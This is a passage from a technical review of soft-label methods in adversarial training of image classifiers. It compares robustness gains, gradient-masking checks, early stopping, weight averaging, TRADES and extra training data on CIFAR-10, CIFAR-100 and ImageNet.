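The attack used in the second step should be chosen carefully. Gowal and colleagues select checkpoints with 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images. In one comparison, they found that training against an attack on the score gap, instead of the usual cross-entropy attack, gave higher accuracy under 40-step PGD (54.7% against 53.9%) but lower accuracy under their full set of attacks (48.8% against 50.8%). A weak attack can similarly lead to the wrong checkpoint, because the epoch with the most masking may look like the most robust one.

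The eighth step shows which differences are too small to trust. Gowal and colleagues report a spread of ±0.23 points in robust accuracy and ±1.20 in clean accuracy over ten runs of ordinary adversarial training. If these are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for robust accuracy and 1.7 for clean accuracy. A one-point gain in clean accuracy from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

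Small changes to the training set-up can affect robustness as much as the choice of method. Takahashi and colleagues found joint distillation from two teachers slightly more robust than distillation from one (51.89% against 51.81%). When they changed the regularisation and used more attack steps in training, distillation from one teacher was more robust (51.78% against 51.39%).

### What the failure patterns mean

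| Result | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises when PGD takes more steps, or one step does more damage than many | The attack is getting stuck | Smoothing alone: 64.0% after 10 steps, 74.8% after 20 |
| Accuracy falls far more than the baseline's between PGD and AutoAttack | PGD is too weak for this network | A large network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training: 71.1% under PGD, 60.6% under stronger attacks |
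| A black-box attack does more damage than gradient attacks | The gradients are misleading | The sign that Chen and Lee looked for |
| Transferred images fool the network more often than a direct attack | The direct attack misses examples that exist | Smoothing alone: 8.2% against 74.8% |
| Accuracy stays well above guessing at 128/255 | The attack is failing, since success is certain at that budget | A grey image gives 10% on CIFAR-10 |
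| Training images look almost perfectly robust, and clean accuracy matches an ordinary network's | The training attack has failed | LTD at temperatures of 15 and 20 |
| The gain appears only at the last checkpoint | The method prevents overfitting but doesn't raise the peak | Early stopping may do as well |

The results for KD-AT-Auto, which labels perturbed images with the tuned predictions of an earlier robust network, show none of the patterns that suggest gradient masking. Dong and colleagues tested its best CIFAR-10 checkpoint with four attacks. Accuracy was 52.1% under 1,000-step PGD, 55.2% under Square Attack, 57.7% under RayS, which uses only the predicted class, and 49.1% under AutoAttack. The two black-box attacks, Square Attack and RayS, were weaker than PGD, as expected without masking. Accuracy was 3.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.3 points for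 the network trained on hard labels. The gain over hard labels was between 1.4 and 2.0 points under all four attacks.

### How large the gains are

A method's gain at the last checkpoint is the amount it raises the peak plus the amount of later decline it avoids. For KD-AT-Auto on CIFAR-10, the 7.38-point gain consists of 1.70 points from the higher peak and 5.68 from the avoided decline.

The table applies the same split to the main methods, in percentage points. Each method's baseline comes from the same study as its result, except for LTD's, which comes from a public leaderboard. The baselines use hard labels, though LTD's baseline, TRADES, uses them only on clean images. A dash marks a figure that the comparison doesn't provide.

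| Method | Data set | Network | Attack | Baseline, best / last | Gain at best | Gain at last | Avoided decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 47.7 / 41.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| KD-AT-Auto | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 47.4 / 41.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Learned smoothening | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 47.7 / 41.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
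| Temporal ensembling | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 47.7 / 41.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| ADR | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 48.8 / 43.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| SGLR | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | 47.7 / 40.2 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| LTD, compared with TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 34 layers | AutoAttack | 53.1 (one checkpoint) | 2.0 | – | – |
| RSLAD with an LTD teacher | CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | – / 40.9 | – | 11.3 | – |
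| AdaAD with IGDM | CIFAR-100 | 18 layers | AutoAttack | – / 18.9 | – | 11.4 | – |

In the five methods that use predictions from the network itself or a similar one, the higher peak accounts for 23% to 40% of the final gain, and a smaller decline after the peak accounts for the rest. With label smoothing, the two contribute equally, but only because it prevents so little of the decline.

The baselines for the two distillation methods at the bottom of the table seem to come from the end of training, which makes the methods' gains look larger. Measured against the peak hard-label results from Dong and colleagues, the gains shrink from more than 11 points to about five. They are still the largest in the table, but they depend on having a suitable robust teacher.

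For comparison, DPLS and virtual classes, which use formulas instead of predictions, gained 2.2 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 under similar attacks.

### Early stopping, weight averaging and TRADES

Early stopping prevents most of the decline without new labels. For the 18-layer network of Dong and colleagues, keeping the best hard-label checkpoint gives 47.4%, only 1.4 points below the final KD-AT-Auto network. Early stopping requires held-out images and regular testing, but not a second training run.

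Early stopping lowers clean accuracy, however, because clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked. With hard labels, VGG-19, an older 19-layer network, had 74.0% clean accuracy at its most robust checkpoint and 80.5% at the end of training. With KD-AT-Auto, it finished at 76.8% and kept nearly all of its robustness. On the four networks that Dong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, KD-AT-Auto's final clean accuracy was 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the early-stopped baseline. The gain is more convincing because it appeared on all four networks.

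Weight averaging is an alternative that takes little compute. Gowal and colleagues found that it raised a 28-layer network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, nearly as much as KD-AT-Auto's gain at the best checkpoint. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

The effects of weight averaging and soft labels overlap only partly. In the ADR experiments, weight averaging added about a percentage point of robust accuracy, and soft labels added another. If a soft-label method includes weight averaging, its baseline should therefore include it too.

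TRADES overlaps more with soft labels. Dong and colleagues tested KD-AT-Auto with several networks and forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and reported accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints for each.

| Network and training | Hard labels | KD-AT-Auto | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, PGD | 42.21 / 39.12 | 44.27 / 44.24 | 2.06 / 5.12 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 47.35 / 41.42 | 49.05 / 48.80 | 1.70 / 7.38 |
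| WRN-28-5, PGD | 49.85 / 42.89 | 51.47 / 51.10 | 1.62 / 8.21 |
| WRN-34-10, PGD | 52.29 / 46.04 | 54.17 / 53.71 | 1.88 / 7.67 |
| ResNet-18, one-step attack | 41.96 / 35.39 | 44.11 / 43.75 | 2.15 / 8.36 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 48.50 / 45.53 | 48.75 / 48.39 | 0.25 / 2.86 |

TRADES alone achieves two-thirds of KD-AT-Auto's gain in peak robustness over hard-label training. Adding KD-AT-Auto to TRADES raises the peak by only 0.25 points, which is within the likely variation between runs. These soft labels therefore offer little extra robustness to someone who already uses TRADES and stops training early.

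### Larger networks and more data

The gain from KD-AT-Auto doesn't shrink as the network grows from about 9 million weights (WRN-28-5) to 46 million (WRN-34-10). ADR's gain almost disappeared on a larger network, though nobody had retuned its settings.

Network size often matters more than the choice of label. In the experiments of Takahashi and colleagues, a distilled student with 1 million weights had 44.3% robust accuracy, one with 11 million had 51.8%, and one with 21 million had 53.5%. Going from 11 million to 21 million weights therefore added 1.7 percentage points, about as much as KD-AT-Auto adds at its best checkpoint.

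Adding training images can help much more. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large web collection to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier gave them hard labels, called pseudo-labels because nobody has checked them. The extra images raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network from 50.8% to 58.4%.

Some pseudo-labels are bound to be wrong, so Gowal and colleagues expected label smoothing to help. They tried five strengths between 0.01 and 0.2 on the extra images, and robust accuracy fell every time. The next table compares these results, given as a range, with those of other changes to the same network.

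| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With the extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Smoothing the original labels | −0.54 to +0.45 | −0.07 to +0.48 |
| Smoothing the pseudo-labels | – | −0.76 to −0.31 |

Smoothing the pseudo-labels does little harm, and the harm doesn't grow steadily with the smoothing strength, but losses in all five comparisons are unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that the extra images were the ones the classifier had scored highest, so most of their labels may have been right. Uniform smoothing would then have weakened many good labels to correct a few bad ones. Choosing the images well mattered about as much as any labelling rule. A new set of 500,000 images, selected with a different classifier, raised accuracy by another 0.7 points.

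Smoothing the original labels also had little effect, with or without the extra data. These networks all used early stopping, so there was no late decline for smoothing to prevent. These experiments did not test labels that depend on the image, such as those of KD-AT-Auto or a robust teacher, which might handle wrong pseudo-labels better. But the gains in the main table come from training on the original images alone, so it is unclear whether they can be added to the 7.6 points from extra data.

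Extra data doesn't remove overfitting either. When Gowal and colleagues trained with the extra images for 800 epochs instead of 400, robust accuracy fell by 1.4 points, even though they kept the best checkpoint of each run.

### Larger photographs and the current benchmarks

The best evidence for soft labels on larger photographs is LTD's four-point gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet, measured on 5,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On a narrower 50-layer network, Chen and Lee found a smaller gain, from 35.0% to 36.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the wider network and 1.6 on the narrower one. The comparison networks came from other researchers, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

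LTD also narrowly led the published CIFAR-10 results without extra data when it appeared. Its network reached 58.19% robust accuracy, while the next best reached 58.04% with about half the width. A comparison at equal size shows more clearly how LTD affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights in training, gave 85.4% clean and 56.2% robust accuracy with hard labels. With LTD labels and a smaller weight on the robustness term, it gave 87.7% and 56.4%. Most of the improvement was in clean accuracy, so a comparison of robust accuracy alone would have missed it.

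Those figures are no longer competitive. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey is 17 points better, and LTD's best CIFAR-100 result is a point below the average of the robust networks listed there. Leaderboard positions are weak evidence about the effect of labels, though, because the networks also differ in size, training data and length of training.

Some entries combine hard and soft labels. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set records of 57.2% without extra data and 65.9% with it, using TRADES, weight averaging and a 70-layer network. Their networks learned from hard labels on clean images and, because of TRADES, from a soft target on perturbed images.
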